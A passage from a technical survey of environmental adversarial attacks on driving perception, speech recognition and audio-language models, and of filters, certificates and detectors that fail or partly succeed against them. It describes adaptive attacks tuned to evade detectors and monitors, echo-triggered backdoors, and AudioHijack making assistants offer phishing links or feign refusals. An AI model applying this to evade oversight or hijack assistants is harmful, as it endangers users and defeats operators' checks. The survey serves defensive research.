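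They then repeated the measurements for the three attacks with full knowledge of the detectors. The attacks succeeded in an average of 57%, 87% and 48% of frames, but the formula gave success rates of only 7%, 45% and 5% against the whole system. The first attack worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a car that stores detected signs would probably have registered this one at that closer range.

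Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks in the car tests, though. The car that did not memorize signs resisted all six attacks tested on it, and the only car they fooled did memorize signs.

The tests may also underestimate the danger at normal speeds. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, which gives a car many chances to store a sign. If the car can detect the sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to store it, it gets about 27 chances at 5 mph but only about five at 25 mph. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would block all of them about 6% of the time at 5 mph and 57% at 25 mph.

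An attack's success at one moment is probably not independent of its success at the next, because neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, the overall chance in the example with 10 moments would be 90% instead of 35%. It could also be lower than 35%, and even zero if every approach contained exactly one moment at which the attack failed. The average success rate per frame is therefore not enough to predict what a car will do. In the car tests, none of the 30 combinations gave mixed results across its three runs, whereas an attack with a 35% chance on each run would give mixed results about two-thirds of the time. Whether an attack worked seems to have depended on the particular car and sign.

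Wang and colleagues did not test shadows or any other environmental effect. The cardboard shadow described earlier caused an error in every frame of its video, so its errors persist over time. But it changed the sign's label instead of hiding the sign, so the effect of the car's memory depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, a speed-limit attack has to work close to the sign; otherwise, the first reading from far away decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe both possibilities but didn't test which applies to these cars.

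### Driving agents in a simulator

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's movements change what its camera records next, so it can recover from an error or drift further off course. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, on three complete driving programs that other teams had entered in a public competition. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, perceive the road with cameras, not LiDAR. The attacker knew the program's neural network and placed a computed pattern in the scene, but could not change the rest of the software.

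Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. In tests on TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a pattern tuned without allowing for changes in light and colour had any effect.

Patterns designed to steer the car failed, even when they fooled the neural network. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the car to follow. If these point too far from the next GPS target on the route, the car ignores them and steers towards the target. Otherwise, a PID controller calculates the steering from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. On a straight road, the pattern made TCP's network aim left into the opposite lane, but the car drove on normally. The researchers then replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane.

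With TCP's GPS rule switched off, the pattern did push the car out of its lane. NEAT still took the turn correctly without its rule, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But earlier research found that such rules can cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

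These results come from a few locations in one simulated town, and the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patterns because daylight bleached their colours. They didn't test shadows or weather. The rule that corrected the steering uses GPS, which doesn't depend on the camera image, so it would work the same way if fog had caused the error, but it would not prevent a false stop.

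### Fog, dirt and false lane lines

In 2020, Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained a fog generator with a reward for changing the steering angle that a second network predicted from a photograph of a road. The reward was designed to produce a change of at least 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. They targeted two steering networks, AutoPilot and Comma AI.

The study reports an average deviation of nearly one radian, but this is the difference between predictions in two kinds of generated fog. The angle predicted in tuned fog differed from the angle predicted in fog made without the reward by an average of 1.09 radians for AutoPilot and 0.76 radians for Comma AI, so the tuning itself had a large effect. In a separate test, retraining the two networks on fog from the same generator reduced the deviations from 1.81 and 1.88 radians to 0.17 and 0.20.

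These are steering-wheel angles. A typical car's front wheels turn about one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel, so holding a 60-degree error for one second at 50 kilometres per hour would move the car roughly two and a half metres sideways, most of the width of a lane. But Machiraju and Balasubramanian used single photographs only 128 pixels square, with no vehicle or simulator, so they couldn't test whether the following frames would have corrected the error.

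Automated lane centring, which keeps a car between the painted lines while the driver supervises, gives an attacker a more direct way to affect steering. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) targeted these systems with dirt-like patterns on the road surface. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) requires no contact with the road. A shaped object on private land beside the road casts a shadow with bright gaps, and the lane detector mistakes a strip of sunlight in the shadow for a painted line. According to the paper, the weakness lies in a processing step meant to remove shadows.

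The attack used a genetic algorithm to tune the shadows against three lane detectors. In closed-loop simulations with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, the car turned left out of its lane, drove into oncoming traffic or left the road, depending on the scenario. The highest violation rate was 100%. The researchers then tested the shadows on a miniature road and on a real car equipped with a Comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device. The real car left its lane.

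That test is direct evidence that a staged shadow can change a car's path, but success against one device is weak evidence about other lane-centring systems. As with shadows on signs, the attack works only at certain times of day, and a cloud can stop it at any moment.

### LiDAR in rain

Many autonomous vehicles also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, studied what rain does to attacks on this sensor. They use a simple formula for the strength of a reflection:

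P(z) = (ρ / z²) · exp(−2 · a · Rᵇ · z), with a = 0.01 and b = 0.6

Here z is the distance to the object in metres, ρ is the object's reflectivity and R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. The factor of 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the rain twice. For an object 20 metres away, the formula gives 35% of the clear-air signal when R is 5 millimetres per hour and less than 5% when R is 30 millimetres per hour. With losses that steep, a person could see only a few tens of metres, so the formula is best treated as a rough fit to sensor data.

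A wet road causes a separate problem because the film of water reflects the laser light away from the sensor, like a mirror. In one comparison, the number of ground points beyond 12 metres fell by more than 90% in heavy rain. The missing points leave holes in the point cloud that look like the "shadows" behind solid objects, where the laser cannot reach.

The attacker in this study uses a synchronised laser to send false pulses to the sensor, either to create a "ghost" car or to hide a real object, while natural rain provides cover. A genetic algorithm searches for the smallest set of false points that works. In simulation, a ghost car needed 20 points or fewer, which are easy to miss in a sparse, noisy point cloud.

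The table gives results for the less detailed of two simulated sensors at 20 to 24 metres. It shows how often the detection software reported a real car when there was no attack, and how often it reported the ghost car. The loose standard requires the reported box to overlap the correct position by more than 10%, and the strict standard by more than 85%.

| Rain per hour | Real car, loose | Ghost car, loose | Real car, strict | Ghost car, strict |
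|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 mm | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 15 mm | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mm | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

This table only partly supports Capraru and colleagues' argument that rain makes attacks easier. By the loose standard, the ghost succeeded every time in clear weather, and in heavy rain it failed as often as the real car. Rain did reduce the number of false points needed at this distance, from 20 to as few as two in some cases. At shorter distances, the attack needed 20 points in every kind of weather. The percentages move in steps of 20, apparently because each covers only five distances.

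The stronger argument is that wet roads can undermine defences. Some LiDAR checks test for the shadow that a solid object should cast in the point cloud, and a ghost in dry weather casts none. On a wet road, the ground points are already missing, so the ghost appears to have a shadow. In the team's experiments, one such check classified ghosts as real cars. Another, designed to find hidden objects, gave false alarms after the attacker added only about 10 points. These failures began at around 10 metres and depended on the wet surface, not on how hard it was raining. The table leaves out the defences because the simulator used to produce it does not model wet roads.

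Rain also restricts the attacker, who needs an unbroken line of sight and must stay close enough to pick up the sensor's pulses. Capraru and colleagues mention an earlier attack on real roads in which both cars moved at about 5 kilometres per hour, 5 to 15 metres apart. The same attack would be much harder in heavy rain at normal speed.

### What a second sensor can correct

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, either before or after the software detects objects. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR, the camera may still detect the person. Zhang and colleagues consider fusion a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, but its effect has seldom been measured. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in their review, the original papers tested only four against a system with fusion.

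Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar gap in 48 papers on attacks against autonomous vehicle perception. Seven of the papers covered attacks on systems that use fusion, which combines data from several sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests. Researchers who defeat one sensor often recommend fusion as a defense without checking that it would have stopped their attack.

Sensor fusion helps only if another sensor measures the same thing. LiDAR can confirm that a sign exists but is poor at reading the number painted on it, so it may not reveal that a shadow has changed the camera's reading. A digital map with speed limits could. But when Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition, 12 mentioned only a camera.

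Bad weather can also degrade several sensors at once. Heavy rain blurs the camera image and leaves fewer LiDAR points, so both sensors are likely to fail on the same object. Rain and fog affect radar less, but radar gives a much coarser picture. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers have studied attacks on radar far less.

An attacker can also try to feed the sensors matching false data. In a simulation, Khan and colleagues pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and added matching points to the LiDAR data, to show that fusion could strengthen the false detection. They assumed that an attacker could produce both signals in the right place at almost the same moment, and they don't claim that the attack would work on a road. A shadow cannot produce the matching LiDAR points, because it doesn't change the shape of the scene.

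### Malicious use and ordinary failures

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and both reviews are surveys of research papers, so the reviews can't establish whether anyone has used such an attack maliciously on a public road. Khan and colleagues mention that companies and others reported 617 crashes involving autonomous vehicles to the US road-safety agency between July 2021 and May 2024, but that figure doesn't show whether any of the crashes involved an attack.

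Vehicles also fail in bad weather without any attack. Machiraju and Balasubramanian cite a Korean competition for autonomous cars, reported in 2014, in which weather alone caused navigation systems to fail. In the LiDAR simulation, with heavy rain and no attack, the software missed a real car at 20 to 24 metres in 80% of cases. A crash in rain or low sun is therefore not by itself evidence of an attack. Investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a shaped object beside the road or laser pulses that did not come from the vehicle's own sensor.

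## Why do input filters and anomaly detectors miss these attacks?

Most input filters and anomaly detectors come from research on norm-bounded noise and rely on its properties. A filter works if the perturbation is small, fine-grained or faint enough to remove without losing anything the model needs. A detector works if attacked inputs look statistically unusual, or if slightly distorting the input stops the attack. Shadows, fog and echoes lack several of these properties. Some generic defences still weaken these attacks, at least until the attacker adapts to the defence.

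### What simple filters can remove

Quantisation rounds every value to one of a few levels. If a filter rounds pixel values to multiples of 32, it removes noise that raises a pixel from 200 to 204, because both values become 192. The average real shadow that Zhong and colleagues measured would lower the same pixel to 86, which the filter rounds to 96, so the shadow remains. Noise sometimes survives too, since a change from 206 to 210 crosses a rounding boundary and becomes a jump from 192 to 224.

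Smoothing replaces each value with an average of its surroundings, so noise that raises one pixel by four steps and lowers the next by four nearly disappears. Inside a shadow, the neighbouring pixels are dark too, so the average is just as dark. Only the shadow's edge changes, becoming softer, like the edge of a real shadow.

Resampling audio discards some samples and fills the gaps by interpolation, which removes high frequencies. An echo is made of copies of the voice, so it has the same frequencies, and a filter that keeps the voice intelligible also keeps most of the echo.

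| Effect | Size of the change | Fine or broad |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow or patch of light | Large | Broad, with a sharp edge |
| Fog or cloud | Large | Mostly broad |
| Rain streaks and drops | Large where they fall | Partly fine |
| Altered reverberation | Large compared with the dry recording | Same frequencies as the speech |

Rain is a partial exception because smoothing can blur thin streaks, though it also blurs the rest of the picture.

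Zhuang and colleagues tested two filters on FogFool, their fog attack on satellite pictures. The first, JPEG compression, discards fine detail. The second, total variation minimisation, deletes half the pixels at random and rebuilds the picture to be as smooth as possible. For comparison, they ran two standard noise attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, through the same filters. The table gives attack success rates for the two cases where the paper reports exact figures.

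| Attack | ResNet50, no filter | ResNet50, JPEG | DenseNet121, no filter | DenseNet121, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 22.8% |
| PGD | 100% | 21.6% | 100% | 23.8% |
| FogFool | 96.6% | 30.1% | 96.5% | 68.3% |

Smoothing left most of the fog's effect intact, as Zhuang and colleagues expected of a broad pattern, but JPEG compression cut the fog's success by more than two-thirds, to only two points above AutoAttack's. This is probably because FogFool's tuning changes each pixel by at most about 10 steps, so compression can damage the tuned part while the thick random fog around it remains.

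These success rates include any errors that the filter itself caused, and a foggy picture that has lost half its pixels is hard to classify anyway. But none of the three attacks accounted for the filters during tuning, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, proposed a filter based on human hearing. It splits speech into short moments and narrow frequency bands and estimates the hearing threshold for each. The threshold depends on the other sounds present, because a loud tone hides quieter ones close to it in frequency or time. The filter keeps a component only if

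S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

S is the strength of the sound at moment n and frequency k, H is the hearing threshold there, and Φ is a safety margin in decibels. If the threshold is 25 decibels, a 30-decibel component is kept at Φ = 0 but removed at Φ = 6. The researchers also removed frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, and trained the recogniser Kaldi on the filtered speech.

An attack that hid its noise below the hearing threshold failed completely because the filter removed the part of the sound that carried the noise. A later, adaptive attack took the filter into account and was meant to make 50 recordings produce the sentence "send secret financial report".

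| Filter setting | Word error rate on ordinary speech | Successful attacks out of 50 | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, hidden noise | 5.90% | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 | none succeeded |

At mild settings, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the hidden noise had against the unprotected system, but it was much louder. The paper's main result is that an attacker must add 24.33 decibels more noise against Dompteur, or about 270 times the energy. That figure compares the first row with Φ = 12, where only two attacks succeeded, so it describes two recordings. The trend across the other rows is better evidence. In a listening test, 355 people found the attacks on the filtered system much easier to notice.

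Eisenhofer and colleagues tried to make adversarial examples audible rather than stop every attack, on the view that an attack loses much of its power if people can hear it. Reverberation undermines this plan because it is already audible and people are used to it.

In the AdvReverb study, Chen and colleagues tested their altered echoes against the same kind of filter. The original version's success rate dropped below 0.5 and approached zero as the filtering became heavier. After they included the filter in the tuning, the success rate stayed above 0.8 even at Φ = 8. The success rate of adapted hidden noise also recovered, to between 0.92 and 1.00, but listeners could easily pick out the noise, while the adapted echo remained harder to recognise.

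Heavy filtering harmed ordinary users more than it harmed the adapted attack. Accuracy on ordinary keywords fell below 0.2, and the error rates for identifying speakers and transcribing speech rose above 0.5. Part of this damage probably comes from using models trained on unfiltered speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that filtering at Φ = 0 raised the word error rate of an unmodified Kaldi from 5.90% to 8.74%, compared with 6.10% for their retrained version. Two of the three systems in the AdvReverb study were ready-made models, and retrained ones might have performed better with the filter. However, retraining would not help the filter remove the echo, because the echo would still be audible.

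### What a robustness certificate covers

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer for a given picture. In randomised smoothing, a common method, the program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise of strength σ to each, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. The certified radius, which is the largest perturbation size the proof covers, grows as more of the copies get the same label, up to about 4σ. It is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

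Suppose a shadow covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture and lowers each colour value there by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It changes about 15,050 values, so the size of the change is 0.4 × √15,050, or about 49. With σ = 1, the certified radius can't exceed 4, so the certificate, though correct, doesn't apply to this shadow.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can also obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. They named their method the Shadow Attack, but it edits pixels and has nothing to do with casting shadows on objects. For a perturbation d, the attack looks for

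maximise over d: L(x + d) − a · C(d) − b · TV(d) − s · D(d)

L rewards wrong answers that stay stable under random noise. C penalises large overall shifts in colour, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. a, b and s set the weights. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which may be very large when measured by the certificate's norm.

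Such a pattern can move the picture deep into the region where the classifier gives a wrong label. The classifier then gives noisy copies of the picture the same wrong label, so the program certifies it. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The certificate is still correct, but only in the sense that no small further change would alter the label.

On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the attacked images had larger average radii than the natural ones at all four noise levels (such as 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5). On the larger ImageNet pictures, this held only at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30), although Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images' radii are larger on average. At the other two levels, the attacked pictures had clearly smaller radii (0.38 against 0.61 and 0.64 against 1.04). To save time, the team tried only 10 of the 999 wrong labels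 for each ImageNet picture, so a longer search might have found larger radii. A defender still can't treat a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

### Distorting the input and comparing the answers

Many detectors rely on the fragility of adversarial examples. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used this idea to protect speech recognisers. Their program transcribes a recording x, distorts it with a function g, transcribes it again, and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much:

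distance( C(x), C(g(x)) ) > threshold

C(x) is the transcript, and the distance is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In one case, a recogniser transcribed an altered recording as "browse to evil dot com". After resampling, the transcript was close to the speaker's actual words, "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about". An ordinary recording would have produced nearly the same text before and after resampling.

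Hussain and colleagues used five distortions to detect four added-noise attacks on 100 recordings. The detection AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. One of the attacks used noise tuned to keep working in simulated rooms, and the detector still caught it nearly every time.

They then let the attacker plan for the detector. The adaptive attack tunes the noise d so that both transcripts match the attacker's sentence τ:

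minimise over d: c · ‖d‖² + c₁ · loss(x + d, τ) + c₂ · loss(g(x + d), τ)

The first term keeps the noise quiet, and the other two make the recogniser return τ before and after the distortion. Quantisation, resampling and simple filtering resisted this attack less well than two methods that rebuild the speech from a compact description. One uses a Mel spectrogram, which records the strength of the sound in bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch. The other uses linear predictive coding (LPC), which describes the speaker's vocal tract as a filter. An attacker could get past the Mel version only with clearly audible noise, so this defence, like Dompteur, partly depends on somebody noticing the sound.

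Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard to the audio-language models that AudioHijack attacks. These models write open-ended answers instead of transcripts, so they compared the model's scores for possible next tokens before and after distortion. Quantisation, resampling, filtering and LPC all gave an AUC below 0.6, barely better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the distortions may fail to remove an altered echo, or that the token scores may be too unstable to show the difference. The echo explanation is plausible for LPC in particular, because LPC preserves the filter that shapes a voice and an altered echo is itself a filter. But the change of scoring method could account for much of the drop. Testing AudioHijack on the same detector with added noise instead of echo would help separate the two explanations.

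The team also tried hiding some of the audio tokens from the model. For each recording, it measured how much this changed the probabilities of the next token:

D = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after masking, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the probabilities of two possible tokens change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, D is about 0.54. If they change from 99% and 1% to 98% and 2%, D is only 0.007.

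Masking gave an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 and equal error rates of 0.21 to 0.36, and it worked better when it hid fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the hijacked models are so confident that masking barely changes their answers. That would reverse WaveGuard's assumption that the attacked input gives the less stable answer.

An altered echo isn't always robust, though. The AdvReverb study tested a detector that added four random room echoes to each recording, put noise into the silent parts, and compared the system's output scores before and after these changes. The table shows the results before and after the attacker included these steps in the tuning.

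| Task | AUC, original attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a keyword | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Identifying a speaker | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Transcribing speech | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The detector worked about as well against the original attack as WaveGuard had against noise. Adding a second echo evidently disrupted the carefully tuned first one. The adaptive attack made the detector almost useless for speaker identification, but it succeeded less often than the original attack, which had no detector to avoid and had success rates of 0.99 for keywords and 0.97 for speakers.

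Detectors can miss these attacks because the distortion they apply is the wrong kind, as ordinary filtering seems to be for echo, or because the attacker has prepared for it. Attackers can also prepare for detectors of ordinary adversarial noise. Hussain and colleagues mention an earlier detector that compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript, and a later attack that fooled it every time.

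TrojanRoom is a backdoor triggered by the echo of a particular room, so the attacker doesn't tune the speech and there is no delicate perturbation to disturb. Chen and colleagues report that the backdoor resisted attempts to disrupt its trigger.

### Asking the model to notice

An operator can also use a prompt to warn a language model about hidden commands. For AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt with examples of normal and hijacked conversations and tested it on Voxtral-Mini. The attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for every goal except making the model refuse a request and making it offer a phishing link. This was an easy test for the defence because the attackers had tuned their recordings without the prompt.

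Another defence had the model compare its finished answer with the user's request and report any mismatch. This caught 28% of attacked answers and wrongly flagged 4% of normal ones. The model was better at recognising answers with an obviously malicious purpose. It almost never caught attacks that made it refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear the audio. Such answers are unhelpful but look like honest replies.

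The reviewing model judges the text of the answer, so this result has little to do with reverberation, and ordinary noise would cause the same difficulty. The echo helps the attack get past people and sound filters, but a check on the answer misses any attack whose wrong answer seems reasonable. Detectors that inspect the model's internal attention use different evidence and do better, as the next section explains.

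### When an echo hides a fake voice

Some detectors instead try to recognise computer-generated speech. Adding an echo can help fake speech evade them, even if the attacker doesn't search for an echo setting that fools them. In *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection*, Luong, Truong and colleagues (2024) added room echoes to the fake clips in a standard test collection, but not to the genuine ones. They used 30 recorded impulse responses and, in a separate test, 15,000 synthetic ones derived from them. The table shows each detector's equal error rate.

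| Detector | No added echo | Recorded echoes | Synthetic echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 26.4% | 39.5% | 34.6% |
| Wav2Vec2 with AASIST | 2.3% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Wav2Vec2 with Conformer | 2.8% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

The paper describes the result as a doubling of the best system's error rate, which is correct for the last detector. The two better detectors still made few mistakes in absolute terms. Luong and colleagues suggest that reverberation covers the small flaws in synthetic speech that detectors need to find. An echo can therefore interfere with detection even if nobody tunes it.

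Playing fake speech aloud and re-recording it did more damage, raising the overall equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2% in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025). The echo was not the only cause, because the loudspeaker and microphone also change the sound. Training the detector with impulse responses from the same rooms reduced the rate to 11.09%, still well above the original 4.7%.

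Luong and colleagues also retrained their detectors with echoes. Training with a large synthetic set lowered the AASIST system's error rate on recorded echoes from 4.0% to 2.5%, but training with only 234 recorded impulse responses raised it to 8.3%. The researchers suspect the system learned those particular echoes too closely. Similarly, in *DeePen* (2025), retraining deepfake detectors on a simple echo improved their score against that echo by 38.1 points but lowered their score against reverberation by 0.6.

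### How well any detector could do

There is a general limit on detection, and it doesn't depend on how the detector works. Suppose a security team sorts recordings by the strength of their echo:

| Echo | Share of clean recordings | Share of attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Strong | 20% | 30% |

If the team flags every strong echo, it catches 30% of the attacks and wrongly flags 20% of the clean recordings, a difference of 10 percentage points. No other rule based on these three groups gives a larger difference. Flagging medium echoes too, for example, catches 60% of the attacks but wrongly flags 50% of the clean recordings.

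This largest possible difference is the total variation distance between the clean and attacked inputs, here 0.1. It gives the bound

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(clean, attacked)

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. The inequality follows directly from the definition, because every detector flags some set of inputs and TV is the largest difference that any such set can produce. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) traces it to Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. Research on detecting AI-generated text made it well known in machine learning. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived a matching limit on the AUC:

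AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When TV is 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUC of 0.595. The same paper constructs a case in which a detector reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter limit can hold in every case.

The bound is a good reason to expect attacks that closely imitate natural inputs to be hard to detect, but it doesn't explain the poor detection results for AudioHijack. The best masking detector had an equal error rate of 0.21, so it caught 79% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of the clean recordings. The gap between those rates is 58 points, so TV was at least about 0.58 in that test. The gap for the self-review defence was only 24 points, so it missed evidence that was available. Similarly, the AUC of 0.55 for adaptive AdvReverb shows only that one detector failed, and a better one might exist.

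TV also depends on which clean inputs the defender assumes, just as the AdvReverb listening test depended on the clips used for comparison. A detector tested on dry speech can score well by flagging any echo, but raise constant false alarms in people's homes, where normal speech also echoes.

Even an attacker who uses only natural effects can't reduce the total variation distance (TV) between clean and attacked inputs to zero unless the model fails on everything. Suppose 1% of natural shadows make a classifier misread a sign, and the attacker uses only these, in their natural proportions. A detector that flagged exactly these shadows would catch every attack and flag 1% of clean inputs, so TV is 0.99. The false alarms would be useful, since the classifier would misread those signs too.

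Such a detector would have to identify the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Tramèr (2021) proved a related result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector reliably accepts clean inputs and rejects every misclassified input within distance e of a clean input. If an attacker moves a clean input by up to e/2, a program with enough computing time could search everything within e/2 of the altered input until it found an input the detector accepted. The search must succeed because the original clean input is within range. Any input it finds is at most e from the original, so the classifier must have labeled it correctly.

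A detector robust to attacks of a given size could therefore be used to build a classifier robust to attacks half that size, although the search would take far too long to be practical. Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The proof holds for different ways of measuring distance, so it isn't limited to faint noise. A claim that a detector catches nearly all harmful shadows deserves the same suspicion.

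### Looking at many inputs together

An attacked input may look natural on its own even though a large set of them does not. In the example above, strong echoes occur in 20% of clean recordings and 30% of attacked ones, so one strong echo is weak evidence of an attack. But the team would expect about 200 strong echoes, give or take 13, among 1,000 clean recordings and about 300 among 1,000 attacked ones, which would make the two sets easy to tell apart.

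*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses this reasoning to argue that detection is possible whenever the total variation (TV) distance is above zero. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the distance requires about four times as many. The argument assumes the samples are independent and all come from the same source. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that it also assumes the defender knows both distributions, which is rarely true for a new attack.

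*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tried to detect ordinary adversarial noise with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. For most datasets and models, 50 attacked inputs were enough for the test to distinguish them from clean data. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* repeated the test with a stronger attack. The test failed with 100 images, and on CIFAR pictures it failed even with 10,000.

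*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that the test had failed because of how researchers had used it. The test could distinguish the sets again once it compared images by features from a neural network, was tuned to be as sensitive as possible, and allowed for attacked images that were not independent of one another. The earlier failure therefore had not shown that attacked and natural images were statistically alike.

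None of these set-level experiments used shadows, weather or reverberation. The approach might still work against such attacks, because a search for harmful settings is likely to favour some positions or shapes over others. An operator could compare all the recordings from one account, or all the pictures of one road sign over a month. The approach is much less useful if there is a single attack among thousands of harmless inputs, or if the attacker needs only one success.

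### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a voice service receives a million recordings, 100 of which contain an attack, and has its model review every answer. At the rates measured for AudioHijack, the review catches 28 attacks and misses 72. It also flags 4% of the 999,900 clean recordings, about 40,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,430 comes from an attack.

The masking detector has a higher AUC but does worse here at its equal error rate of 0.21. It would catch 79 attacks and raise about 210,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 2,660 would be a real attack. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. A detector that caught 28 attacks could wrongly flag only 28 clean recordings if half of its alarms were to be real, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.003%.

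Such a low false-alarm rate is especially hard to reach for environmental effects, because echo, fog and shadow are common in clean inputs. A service can't send 40,000 people a security warning to stop 28 attacks, but it might ask them to confirm an action before the assistant sends an email. A car can't brake at every suspicious shadow, because unnecessary braking is dangerous.

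## Which other checks catch some of these attacks?

A defence can monitor what the model does with the input, compare the input with information that the attacker probably can't change, or undo one particular effect. None of these requires judging whether a shadow or an echo looks out of place. An operator can also accept that some attacks will get through and limit what the model can do afterwards.

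### Signs inside the model

Chen and colleagues found that they could detect AudioHijack by the way it draws a voice assistant's attention to the altered recording and away from the user's request. They measured the attention weights on the recording and on the request while the model wrote its answer, and subtracted one from the other:

D = W(recording) − W(request)

A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, so D is a long list of numbers covering all of them. The researchers reduced each list to the few combinations of numbers that varied most, then trained a simple classifier to separate normal recordings from hijacked ones. The classifier caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

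The same team got much worse results from sound filters, masking and asking the model to review its own answer. If the test contained equal numbers of normal and attacked recordings, the attention detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the normal ones. In the earlier example of a million recordings with 100 attacks, it would catch 93 attacks and raise about 19,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 205 would be real. That ratio is seven times better than self-review's, but there would still be too many false alarms to block recordings automatically.

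The team also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and steered the model's attention less strongly. This attacker's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the detector caught only 69% of the attacks and 90% of its alarms were correct. A more determined attacker could include the detector's score in the tuning and might do better. That improvement may be limited, because attention to the altered recording rose during tuning even when the program didn't reward it. The check also needs the model's attention weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't run it.

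Vehicles can check one vision model against another. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, with a segmentation model, which traces their outlines. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is

C = 2 · C₁ · C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

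C₁ is the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and C₂ is the same share for the segmentation model. If the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation model finds 8, and 6 of them match, C is about 0.67. If an attack makes the detector report 30 objects, of which only 3 match, C falls to 0.16.

The researchers tuned added noise against one model at a time and tested 30 pairs of models. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and above 0.95 for most. The check worked even when the noise caused errors in both models. In one pair built on the same type of network, noise tuned against the detector also cut the segmentation model's accuracy score from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models made different mistakes. The check adds modest overhead if the vehicle already runs both models. The tests didn't include shadows or weather, and the check may miss a shadow that makes a classifier read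 "25" as "35", because the sign's box and outline don't change.

### Comparing cameras and moments

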